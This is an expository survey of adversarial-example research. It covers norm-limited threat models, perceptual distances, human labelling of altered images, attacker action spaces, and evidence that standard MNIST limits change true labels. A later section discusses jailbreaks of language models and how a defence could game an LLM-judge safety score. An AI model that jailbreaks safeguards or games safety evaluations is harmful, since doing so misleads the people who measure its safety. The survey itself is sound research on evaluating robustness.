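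On ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues compared their measure, Projected Displacement, with ℓ2, ℓ∞ and DreamSim, a newer perceptual distance fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity. The safe changes were 150 standard corruptions (30 types, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities), each applied to 5,000 images. The unsafe changes were differences between two photographs with different labels. No ℓ∞ limit could exclude the unsafe changes without also excluding many of the corruptions. Limits on Projected Displacement or DreamSim could exclude them and still allow most corruptions. Projected Displacement did this without using human similarity judgements, and it was more tolerant of heavy blur and noise than DreamSim. Both measures gave high values to the most severe weather and digital corruptions.

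The experiment tests an easy version of the problem, since every unsafe change replaces one whole photograph with another. It doesn't cover small edits that change a label, which are the hard cases for norms. For the safe changes, Muthukumar and colleagues assume that the corruptions preserve labels, and they support this by inspecting examples themselves.

They also retested six robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet. When they also limited Projected Displacement, the best model's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and another's from 4% to 17%. They interpret the increase as a sign that the new limit removes unsafe changes, but the evidence for that is weak. They define the test with a Projected Displacement limit of 16/255 too, or about 0.06, far below the threshold of 1 in their own theory. They also ran a standard attack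 and moved the results back inside the limit afterwards, and they acknowledge that an attack designed for the new limit would often be stronger.

### Whether a distance can match the true labels

Tramèr and colleagues raise a general objection to the search for a better distance. They call a distance *aligned* with the labelling oracle O if every input x is closer to all inputs that share its true label than to any input that doesn't. If a distance isn't aligned, some x is farther from an input x₁ of its own class than from the nearest input x₂ of another class. If the budget is too small to reach x₂, the model can still get x₁ wrong, but a budget that includes x₂ requires the model to mislabel it.

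Their Lemma 4 states that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone who could build such a distance could therefore build a perfect classifier, and would have no further need for the distance. With an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, we can give any new input the label of the nearest example. That label is always right, because the example from the input's own class is closer than all the others. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we get an aligned distance by setting it to 0 between inputs that the classifier puts in the same class and 1 between all others.

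The lemma is correct, but alignment is a much stronger property than a threat model needs. Alignment requires a close-up of a goldfinch to be nearer to a photograph of a distant goldfinch in flight than to the same close-up with a sparrow edited in. A measure of visual similarity should not meet this requirement. The distance in the second half of the proof would let an attacker swap any goldfinch photograph for any other, which is far more than a small change.

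A threat model requires only the local property that every input within the budget of x has the same label as x. For very small budgets, this is easy to satisfy without a classifier for all images, as Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about changes below 1/255 shows. The property becomes harder to satisfy as the budget grows. If the permitted regions around labelled images covered every possible image, finding the region that contains an image would again amount to perfect classification.

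A version of the lemma also holds for distances that are nearly aligned. Suppose a distance misorders a share η of random triples (an input, another of its class and one of a different class). With C classes and one random example of each, the nearest-example rule then errs on at most a share (C − 1) × η of inputs. For ten classes and η = 1%, the bound is 9%. Conversely, a classifier that errs on 1% of inputs gives a distance that misorders at most 3% of triples. Approximate distances are therefore about as hard to build as approximate classifiers, and good approximate classifiers already exist for ordinary images.

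But these are averages, and an attacker searches for the exceptions. LPIPS is built from the same kind of network it is supposed to test, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that attackers can fool both LPIPS and DreamSim. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class with the natural images that people would assign to it. A network can classify nearly every photograph in a test set correctly and still confidently assign to a class a great many images that no person would put there.

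One response is to build the distance from networks trained to resist attacks. The 2025 paper on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, does this. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) does too. It looks for the smallest meaningful change that would alter a model's prediction, and observes that the choice of distance determines whether the result is meaningful or adversarial. Robust training should make such a distance harder to exploit, but it doesn't ensure that the network's category boundaries match people's. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined ImageNet models from RobustBench trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, and found that their category boundaries can still differ substantially from people's. It concludes that establishing agreement with people requires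 testing for it directly.

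## The case for letting human labellers decide each input

Some researchers don't use a distance at all. They argue that when the task is to recognise what people recognise, we can find out what an altered image shows by asking people. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) give the example of a stop sign in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. An attacker limited to small changes can put stickers on an existing sign, but a less restricted attacker can make a new one, in a different font or size, designed to make a model misread it. The new sign may lie far outside any norm limit around a photograph of the old one, but drivers would recognise it, and the model should too. Song and colleagues conclude that any input that fools a model without confusing people is a potential threat.

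The argument applies only to tasks where human recognition determines the right answer. If ten people read a handwritten digit as a 5, there is little left to find out, whereas their opinion of a tumour on a scan is only an estimate that a biopsy can overturn.

### Three definitions of error

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers were using three definitions of a successful attack. All three start from the model's answer on the altered input, f(x + δ), but they compare it with different things:

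- *Prediction change* compares it with the model's own answer on the original, so an attack succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).
- *Corrupted instance* compares it with the true label of the original, so an attack succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ O(x). Robust accuracy uses this definition.
- *Error region* compares it with the true label of the altered input, so an attack succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ O(x + δ).

The definitions agree if the model is right about x and no permitted δ changes the true label. Otherwise they can disagree, as in this small example of the kind Diochnos and colleagues study. An input is a string of three bits, all eight strings are equally likely, and the attacker may flip one bit. The true label is the first bit. The model outputs 1 only when all three bits are 1, so it is wrong about 100, 101 and 110 even without an attack.

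Suppose the attacker gets 011 and flips the first bit, producing 111. The model's answer changes from 0 to 1, and so does the true label. The model is right, but the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions both count this as a successful attack. If the attacker instead gets 000 and flips the first bit, producing 100, the model still answers 0 although the true label is now 1. Only the error-region definition counts this mistake. The table gives the number of strings on which an attacker with at most one flip succeeds, for this model and for a perfect one.

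| Definition | Model that needs all three bits | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Corrupted instance | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Error region | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The perfect model does worst under the first two definitions because it correctly changes its answer whenever the first bit changes.

The gap can be much larger for longer inputs. Suppose the true label depends on 5 bits, while the model requires those 5 and 95 others to be 1. By the formulas of Diochnos and colleagues, an attacker has to flip about 50 bits on average to change the model's answer, but at most 6 to make it wrong. They therefore recommend the error-region definition when the altered input is supposed to be misclassified. The corrupted-instance definition still makes sense when the aim is to recover what a damaged input originally was.

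Defining error is separate from estimating it, so someone can accept the error-region definition and still use the old label as an estimate of the correct one. Asking people to label the changed input avoids assuming that the old label still holds, but it requires assuming that their answers are right.

### Images with no original

Song and colleagues needed labellers because they generated their images from scratch, so there was no original image whose label they could reuse. They trained a generator, a network that produces new images of a requested class, and searched for inputs that made it produce images the target model would assign to another class. A second classifier helped to keep each image in the requested class. *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that passing that classifier doesn't ensure that an image looks realistic to people.

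Song and colleagues had five Mechanical Turk workers label each image and took the majority's answer as its true label. Workers could also choose "N/A" if an image was not legitimate or fitted no class. To check the method, the researchers had workers label ordinary MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the official labels.

One experiment tested an attack on two MNIST models with certified robustness, using 1,000 generated images of each digit per model. The models' answers differed from the digit requested from the generator on every image, so without human labellers the success rate would have been 100%. The labellers confirmed the requested digit for 86.6% of the images against one model and 88.8% against the other. For the digit 1 they confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3%, so about half of the apparent successes for that digit were images that people did not see as a 1.

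The stronger model's certificate guaranteed that no attack with a budget of 0.1 could succeed on more than 5.8% of the training images. That guarantee doesn't apply to images far from the training data, so the 88.8% is consistent with it, but the result does show that the certificate covered little of the original problem.

These images kept their labels even though workers who saw a generated digit beside a real one picked out the generated digit about 77% of the time. Song and colleagues chose digits and the sex of faces because workers would find them less ambiguous than the classes of CIFAR-10. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) later extended the approach to photographs of scenes. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 altered images, and 99.2% of majority votes matched the intended class.

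Researchers who test unrestricted attacks on people don't always ask them for labels. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) changed the colours or textures of photographs. They showed 598 workers an altered and an unaltered image for three seconds and asked them to choose the realistic one. The workers chose the recoloured image 47.6% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. This is good evidence that the recoloured images look natural, but the workers never said what the images showed.

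### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a public contest in which people would decide every case. Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers would have full access to the model and could submit any image. A defence would lose if it confidently gave the wrong answer on a single image that was unambiguously a bird or a bicycle. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures.

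The organisers wanted a task on which people could reliably label arbitrary images. At least three labellers would see each submission and, for each class, answer "definitely yes", "definitely no" or one of two unsure options. "Definitely" meant that the labeller was confident no other labeller would guess the opposite. An image counted as unambiguous only if every labeller answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object also had to fill at least half the image, with no part hidden or cut off, and could not be a toy or a painting. A defender who disagreed could appeal to a review board.

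Under these rules, it doesn't matter whether an altered image kept its original label. An attacker could turn a picture of a bicycle into one of a bird and win if the model still answered "bicycle". The contest would therefore have caught the invariance-based adversarial examples that robust accuracy misses.

The contest apparently never reached that stage. The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, which needed no labellers. In the project's repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, they list a December 2019 entry that scored 100% on every test and write that they are preparing the full contest. The repository was last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's index page for the project, *unrestricted adversarial examples*. The perfect score is weak evidence of general robustness, because Brown and colleagues had themselves stopped two of the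 three warm-up attacks with a trivial defence that added random noise and hid the model's confidence.

### Judging the original and then the altered image

Image generators sometimes fail to produce the intended object. If people don't recognise an attacked image as a volcano, the attack may have made it unrecognisable, or it may never have looked like one. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, separated these cases by having labellers judge the image before and after the attack.

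One method generates an image of a known class and then adjusts the generator's internal values until a classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer. In one example, the classifier's answer changes from "volcano" to "goldfish" after the sky darkens, lava erupts and a rocky outcrop appears. Anyone comparing the pictures would notice the changes, and the second shows a different event, but both show a volcano.

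Five people judged each original. They could say that it showed the named class, showed something else, was unclear, or showed nothing meaningful. Dunn and colleagues discarded the image if the majority didn't see the named class, which happened to about 53 of every 192 originals. Without this step, those images would have looked like failures of the attack. The people who had accepted the original then judged the altered version. If most of them no longer saw the named class, the attack had failed on that image. This second panel could have three, four or five members, so a tie was possible. Seeing the original first might also incline people to keep seeing the same thing.

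With this check, Dunn and colleagues could study changes far larger than a norm budget allows. Changes to coarse features such as shape had to average 97 and 89 on the generator's internal scale to fool two ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Averages of 33 and 29 were enough for two classifiers trained against small pixel changes, so that training had made them easier to fool with coarse changes.

However, their procedure does not apply the full error-region definition. If people saw an altered image of a volcano as a lake and the classifier called it a goldfish, the classifier would be wrong, but the procedure would count the image as a failed attack. Song and colleagues likewise counted only images that people assigned to the requested class. Both papers may therefore understate how often the models were wrong on the tested images.

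### Letting people steer the search

In the work above, people check images after a computer has found them. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, brought people into the search itself. Their method is an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Generate a group of altered images at random around a current best guess.
2. Hide those that the model still classifies like the original.
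3. Ask a person to pick the few remaining images that look closest to the original.
4. Move the guess towards those images, and repeat.

The algorithm only needs people to pick the best candidates, so nobody has to put a number on how different two images look. Salamati and colleagues say that people are poor at giving such numbers but good at stating preferences.

Twenty people each chose the 5 closest images from sets of up to 20, in a test of whether the outcome depends on who chooses. A participant's choices differed from the group's by 0.73 images on average. Five random picks from 20 would differ by 3.75 images, so people agreed well, though smaller sets would produce more agreement by chance. The five images closest by the sum of all pixel changes differed from people's choices by 1.18 images.

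In this search, human judgments replace the distance measure but not the labelling oracle. People choose the image that looks most like the original. If all the candidates are poor, even the closest may no longer show the same thing, so someone still has to check its label at the end.

### What a voting rule does

"Ask people" is not yet a procedure, because people disagree and somebody has to turn their answers into one label. Suppose an attacker has altered a 3, and a share p of all people would now call it a 5, while everyone else would still call it a 3. We ask ten people, chosen at random and answering independently, and count the label as changed if at least seven say 5. The probability of this is

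P = Σ_{j=7}^{10} C(10, j) p^j (1 − p)^{10−j},

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from ten. For p = 0.6 the four terms are 0.215, 0.121, 0.040 and 0.006, which add up to about 38%. For p = 0.8 the total is about 88%. An image that most people would relabel therefore usually fails the test at 60% and usually passes at 80%.

The table compares this rule with a simple majority (at least six of ten) and with unanimity. Each rule applies the same threshold to "still a 3", so an image gets no label if no answer reaches the threshold.

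| Would relabel | Rule | Changed | Unchanged | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Majority | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| 60% | 70% | 38% | 5% | 56% |
| 60% | Unanimous | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 99% |
| 80% | Majority | 97% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 80% | 70% | 88% | 0.1% | 12% |
| 80% | Unanimous | 11% | under 0.1% | 89% |

A majority rule settles most cases but often gives a disputed image a definite label. Requiring all ten people to agree almost never does this, but it also rejects most images on which four in five people agree. Tramèr and colleagues require *more* than 70% agreement, which means eight people out of ten, whereas "at least 70%" would mean seven. Requiring eight instead of seven lowers the chance of a definite label from 38% to 17% for the disputed image, and from 88% to 68% for an image on which four in five agree.

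The number of labellers matters as much as the rule for combining their answers. The contest required unanimity but planned for as few as three labellers. If 60% of labellers would call an image definitely a bird and definitely not a bicycle, three chosen at random would all do so about 22% of the time. Brown and colleagues expected attackers whose images were rejected to upload similar ones, and they allowed ten submissions a day. If a new panel judged each submission, an attacker who uploaded ten near-copies of this image would have about a 91% chance of getting at least one accepted. The defenders' right of appeal was therefore an important part of the design.

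Researchers also have to decide what to do with images that get no label. In the contest, a model could give any answer on them without penalty. Song and colleagues counted them as failed attacks, and Dunn and colleagues did the same with altered images. These choices favour the model, so a stricter rule for assigning labels makes a model look more robust. That is cautious when researchers want to prove that an attack works, but not when they want to prove that a model is safe, because a model may face ambiguous images in use and ought to do something sensible with them. Petersen and Zech have a third value for nonsensical inputs, but a picture that half of people call a 3 and half call a 5 is not nonsense, and neither label describes it well.

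### Expense, delay and the lack of guarantees

Song and colleagues' experiment on the two certified models required five votes on each of 20,000 images, or 100,000 judgements. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) used labellers for only one of its target models "for cost reasons". Dunn and colleagues lacked the resources to have their results on faces labelled and relied on their own inspection. Using people to steer a search can take even more judgements per image. One version of Salamati and colleagues' method needed 180 rounds of choices for a single image. Software such as the toolbox in *How Real Is Real?* (2024) makes such studies easier to run, but people still have to look at the images.

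Using labellers during training would be even less practical. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, with five votes on each, would take 250,000 judgements. Labellers also can't provide a gradient, which shows which way to adjust each pixel.

Labelling also takes time. The contest would have collected attacks until Friday night and then sent them to labellers, with appeals to follow. An automatic test can check an image's distance from the original almost instantly.

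Labellers also can't support a certificate, because a certificate has to cover inputs that nobody has looked at. Brown and colleagues offered 90 days without a successful attack as a substitute, but that result depends on how hard the attackers tried and proves nothing about the images they didn't submit.

Dunn and colleagues describe a compromise in which people label a sample of altered images. Researchers then plot how often the true label changes as the alterations get larger, and choose a maximum size at which this is acceptably rare. Later experiments can use that limit without labellers. Researchers still have to decide how many wrong labels they will accept, because a lower limit lets fewer through but also rules out many harmless alterations.

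## The case for starting from what an attacker can do

Labellers can report what an altered input shows, but researchers still have to decide what an attacker needs it to show. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that researchers should base this decision on a real security problem. A spammer, for example, wants an advertisement to reach the inbox and doesn't care how much it differs from an earlier message. On this view, the size of a change matters only if it limits a real attacker.

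Gilmer and colleagues call an input adversarial if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake, whether or not the attacker started from a correctly classified input. By contrast, they found well over fifty papers on defences that use norm-limited rules, under which the attacker has to start from a random input in the dataset.

### Five action spaces

An attacker's action space is the set of inputs the attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five, according to whether the attacker can choose the starting point and what the result has to be like:

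- *Indistinguishable perturbation.* The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect by comparing it with the original.
- *Content-preserving perturbation.* The attacker receives an input and may change it in any way that keeps the content. A picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
- *Non-suspicious input.* The attacker may submit anything that a person would take for a real input.
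- *Content-constrained input.* The attacker may submit anything that carries the required content, such as any picture of a cat or any program that does a certain kind of damage.
- *Unconstrained input.* The attacker may submit anything at all.

These don't form a simple scale from strict to loose. A crudely edited film keeps its content but looks suspicious, while an ordinary voicemail arouses no suspicion and doesn't have to resemble any earlier recording.

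### The viewer and the bystander

Suppose someone illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match, and an automated system looks for copies of the copyrighted broadcast to shut down. The attacker has to start from this match and keep it enjoyable to watch. Viewers know the stream is unlicensed and will put up with obvious edits, so they are in effect on the attacker's side. This is a content-preserving attack, and Gilmer and colleagues note that it already happens, often with large and obvious changes.

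An attacker targeting a voice assistant wants it to obey a command in a sound that seems innocuous to anyone in the room. The sound doesn't have to resemble a particular recording. Gilmer and colleagues admit that this example also assumes that somebody is listening and that the device doesn't confirm the command aloud. If nobody is there, the attacker can use any sound.

Researchers have played altered audio to people, but few have asked whether a bystander would notice anything suspicious. According to *Can you hear me now?* (2020), an influential study of hidden commands asked listeners to transcribe the clips, and none of them could. This suggests that they didn't understand the commands, but meaningless noise might still make them suspicious. The survey in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) came closer to testing for suspicion. For each clip, 25 people answered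 "Did you hear anything abnormal?" before learning that it contained a voice.

The results depend on what listeners are asked. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), 83% of listeners heard noise in the subtler altered clips, compared with 6% for clean audio. When they heard an altered clip and its original, they picked out the original 89% of the time but called the two different only 71% of the time. In *SirenAttack* (2019), people recognised the original word in 92% of altered clips and 93.5% of unaltered ones, although 38.5% of participants found the altered clips a little noisy. The *SirenAttack* clips would work for an attacker who must preserve the word, but not for one who must leave no audible trace.

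### What to ask a rater

The table turns each action space into a question for a human rater.

| Action space | Example | Question for the rater | Rater sees the original? | Rater needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | None agreed | Can you find any difference between these two? | Yes | Yes |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Unlicensed stream | Is this the same match, and can you follow it? | Yes | Yes |
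| Non-suspicious input | Voice assistant with a bystander | Did anything seem out of the ordinary? | No | Yes |
| Content-constrained input, for people | Spam | What is this message advertising? | No | Yes |
| Content-constrained input, for machines | Malware | None: run the program and see what it does | – | No |
| Unconstrained input | Stolen phone with face recognition | None: see whether the phone unlocks | – | No |

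For indistinguishable and non-suspicious inputs, the question is whether anyone notices something. For content-preserving changes, it is whether the meaning is the same, and for content-constrained inputs, it is close to asking for a label. The scheme also suggests that boxing fans should judge the stream and that people busy with something else should judge the sound. Morris and colleagues later built their constraints for text on this scheme.

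Researchers do not need human labels to decide whether an altered program is still malware, because malware is defined by what it does. Carlini and colleagues defend norm limits for images but accept that changes to malware need not be small as long as the program keeps its harmful behaviour. Researchers can check that it does by running the altered program on an isolated machine, though the test covers only the conditions they try.

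A computer can also check some kinds of input against written rules. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) describes this for data such as records of network traffic. The attacker can't change some of the values, and others have to stay consistent with one another. An altered record is realistic if it satisfies every rule, provided the rules capture all the real constraints.

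Phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords, have to get past both a detector and a person. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) therefore showed people pages that had already fooled a detector. Each participant rated 15 screenshots on a six-point scale from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate". One group of 235 people saw genuine pages mixed with unaltered phishing pages, and another 235 saw genuine pages mixed with altered phishing pages.

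| Phishing pages | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| Altered by the researchers: added typos | 85% |
| Altered by the researchers: three other kinds of change | 50–56% |
| Altered by real attackers | 63% |

The unaltered pages are the right baseline because an attacker only needs a page that deceives about as many people as before. Three of the four laboratory changes met that standard. One of the three altered the page's appearance more than the typos did, so the size of a visual change was a poor guide to how much suspicion it raised. Real attackers' pages were easier to recognise as phishing than the unaltered ones, but they had evaded a commercial detector, which suggests that criminals will accept some extra suspicion to get past such detectors. The participants knew that the study was about phishing, so ordinary users would probably recognise fewer of these pages.

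### Does anyone need an indistinguishable change?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker could succeed only by making a change indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. An attacker may prefer a subtle change, perhaps to avoid discovery for longer, but can usually fall back on a more visible one. Gilmer and colleagues are unconvinced by the altered stop sign, a standard example in this literature, because self-driving cars already have to cope with signs that have fallen over or are missing.

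Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, reply that ad-blocking fits the usual rules perfectly. Some ad-blockers use a classifier to recognise advertisements by their appearance. An advertising network has to get a particular advertisement past the classifier, so it can't choose its starting point. It can also study the classifier in full, because the software runs on users' own computers. Tramèr and colleagues add that users should not notice the attack. Ad-blocking is a good example of an attacker with a fixed starting point, but a weaker example of one who needs the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original. Users can't compare the advertisement with the original, and they would still see it on their screens if its texture were slightly odd.

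An attacker who can choose the starting input may not need to change it. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. This would be easier against the robust model at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard than against the best undefended model. The robust model misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images, so the attack would take about 16 attempts on average, compared with about 200 for the undefended model, which misclassifies 0.5%.

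Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with his co-authors about how much weight to give such errors. He argues that it also matters how easily attackers can find and repeat an error, and that researchers should estimate how often a model will actually face an attack. With the leaderboard's figures, the robust model gains 73.71 percentage points on attacked images and loses 5.82 on ordinary ones. If a share p of images are attacks within the budget, it is more accurate overall when

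73.71 × p > 5.82 × (1 − p),

which means when p is above about 7.3%. The calculation assumes that attackers keep to the budget, which is the assumption that Gilmer and colleagues question.

### What a toy problem is good for

Much research on small perturbations has nothing to do with security, and Gilmer and colleagues exempt it from their criticism. Goodfellow argues in a footnote that work revealing fundamental shortcomings of neural networks is useful basic research. Carlini and colleagues also value robustness as a measure of progress towards human abilities. Models match or outperform people on some tasks under ordinary conditions, yet small changes to the input can make them do worse than "the most uninformed human". This measure depends on people still giving the original answer after the input is changed, even if no attacker would make such a change.

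Norm limits also make progress measurable. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends them partly because nobody can formally specify semantic similarity in general. Gilmer and colleagues concede much of this point, since there is no obvious function for determining whether a change preserves content. They suggest leaving whole families of content-preserving changes out of training, then testing the model on them, but the score then depends on which families researchers think of.

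A toy problem is useful for security to the extent that its solutions work against real attacks. According to Gilmer and colleagues, researchers began studying norm-limited examples as a toy problem and hoped the solutions would generalise, but the best solutions mostly optimised the metric itself. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which was then the best defence at its budget of 0.3, on images with large changes that left the digit untouched. The model classified none of them correctly. They call this unsurprising because its designers had trained it only for small changes.

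Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested whether training models on unrealistic adversarial examples protects them against realistic ones outside image recognition. Unrealistic examples are tempting to use because realistic ones took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to generate. Training on unrealistic examples effectively protected models that detect botnets (networks of hijacked computers), but it brought little or no benefit for text classification and malware detection, however many examples were used. The unrealistic examples helped when they moved inputs in similar directions to the realistic attacks and about as far.

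### Attacks on language models

Research on large language models has largely dropped limits on the input, as Gilmer and colleagues recommended for cases where real attackers face none. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why and describes what was lost. Attacks on image classifiers needed a limit because changing an image too much could change its correct label. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. That content is unacceptable whatever the input was, so there is no label to preserve and no natural limit to set.

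Without a limit on how much an attacker can change the input, researchers can no longer compare scores or certify robustness, and they lose a clear criterion of success. A program can count misclassified images, but "harmful" has no formal definition. It is also unclear which inputs should count as attacks, because repeating harmful text on request reveals no new weakness in the model. Human raters are therefore needed again, this time to judge the model's output.

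Researchers often use another language model to judge whether outputs are harmful, and Rando and colleagues object that this can make the measurement circular. A defence could use the same judge internally and block everything it flags, which would earn a perfect safety score even if the judge missed real harm. Human judges can struggle too, because a non-expert can't easily tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

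*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) illustrates both problems. Its human labellers graded how far a response complied with a harmful request, and a response could count as harmful even if its instructions would fail. The labels therefore measure willingness to help more than danger. Several judge models agreed with these labels only slightly more often than chance. In one comparison, the attack that had seemed strongest turned out to be the weakest after correction for the judges' false alarms. However, the labellers saw only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the near-chance result applies to a selected and probably harder set of cases.

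Rando and colleagues consider the reply that researchers have just moved from toy problems to the real one. They accept that demonstrating an attack is valuable when the potential harm is clear, even if nobody can measure it precisely. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formal problems like the norm-limited one, and they want researchers to state which purpose each paper serves. They add that if researchers can't solve these problems, they have little hope of solving broader ones. That is plausible for a model on its own, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender can also change the system around it. For example, a voice assistant that announces every command it receives would alert the bystander, even if its speech recognition were as easy to fool as before.

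## Do the usual limits leave the label unchanged?

Norm-limited robustness makes sense as a goal only if no permitted change alters the right answer. Several groups have tested this by altering images within a limit and asking people what they see. The usual MNIST limit, 0.3, lets an attacker change the human label of a fifth to a quarter of digits. The usual CIFAR-10 limit, 8/255, probably allows this for a few per cent of images, but that estimate depends on three raters from one research team. Apparently nobody has published a count for ImageNet's usual limit, 4/255.

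### Turning one digit into another

In their 2020 paper on invariance and sensitivity, Tramèr and colleagues looked for the smallest change that makes people read an MNIST digit differently. A computer can't search for this directly, because it has no labelling oracle. They therefore borrowed shapes from real digits of other classes. To alter an 8 by changing as few pixels as possible, their program does the following:

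1. It takes the training digits that aren't 8s and makes copies of them, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%.
2. It finds the copy closest to the 8, for example a 3.
3. It marks the pixels where the two differ by more than half the brightness range, and groups them into clusters.
4. It tries every combination of clusters and uses an image generator to estimate which result is the most plausible digit.

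The successful changes altered 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. For ℓ∞, the program chooses a class that gives convincing results (a 1 becomes a 7 or a 4) and moves each pixel's value as far towards a digit of that class as the limit allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the answers agreed on a new label. Everyone agreed on the label for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

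| Limit | Labels changed by the program | Labels changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The row for 0.3 matters most because people use that limit. The 21% is based on 100 digits, so its margin of error is about 8 points. The paper's most striking number, 88%, comes from a limit a third larger and from one person's deliberate work on 50 digits. But all of these figures are lower bounds in one sense, since a failed attempt doesn't prove that no permitted change would have worked.

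The results also show a flaw in the argument that an MNIST pixel means "ink" or "no ink". At a limit of 0.4, an attacker can draw a new stroke in 40% grey and fade the old ink to 60%. Rounding each pixel recovers the original digit, but a person sees the grey stroke. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, describes a classifier that rounds every pixel first. This classifier withstands most ℓ∞ attacks, but a 1 and an altered copy that people read as a 4 can become identical after rounding, so it cannot tell them apart.

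### How robust models classify the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues then ran existing models on the digits that people now read differently. Here they used the most common human answer, without the 70% requirement. The table gives the share of these digits on which each model agreed with people. Mądry and colleagues trained the second model against ℓ∞ changes of 0.3. The third, Binary-ABS, is a robust model that reduces each pixel to black or white.

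| Altered digits | Undefended | Trained at 0.3 | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% |
| ℓ0 | 80% | 56% | 47% |

The two robust models do well when scored against the original labels. One scores 92% under attack at 0.3, and the other, Binary-ABS, scores 60% at 0.4. Yet both agree with people less often than the undefended model does. The comparison is small, since the top row covers only about 21 digits, and 33% of those is about seven. The undefended model also missed most of the changes at 0.3, so robust training seems to worsen an existing problem.

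Another group had published a model certified to keep the correct original label on 87% of test digits at a limit of 0.4. The model gave the original label to 96% of the 100 digits that the program had altered at that limit. Its labels matched people's on 63% of those digits (60% in the paper's introduction) and on 12% of the handmade ones.

People changed their answer on 37% and 88% of these digits, so a model that always repeated the old label would score the same. So would any model that fully met the 0.4 standard, which means the low agreement is due more to the limit than to this model. The proof is correct, but for many digits it guarantees an answer that people consider wrong.

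### Why one limit can't prevent both kinds of error

Tramèr and colleagues argue that this is a general problem, because norms don't rank every change that alters the label as larger than every change that preserves it. By Lemma 4, a distance that did so would amount to a perfect classifier. With a small limit, the model can still fail on larger changes that preserve the label, while a large limit makes it keep its old answer on some images whose label has changed.

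They tested this by training a series of MNIST models with ℓ∞ limits between 0 and 0.4. The larger the limit, the less often the model agreed with people on digits whose label had changed. A model trained at 0.2 gets only 6% right under an ordinary attack at 0.3, so its robustness barely extends past its own limit. Yet at 0.3 it already misses more label changes than an undefended model, so its insensitivity extends further than its robustness.

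Tramèr and colleagues report higher vulnerability even in models that are robust only to changes below 0.1. I would not read this as evidence that such limits are too large, because training within a small limit may never require the model to give a wrong answer, and the extra errors occur on changes larger than the limit. But it does mean that a cautious limit doesn't prevent robust training from causing errors beyond that limit.

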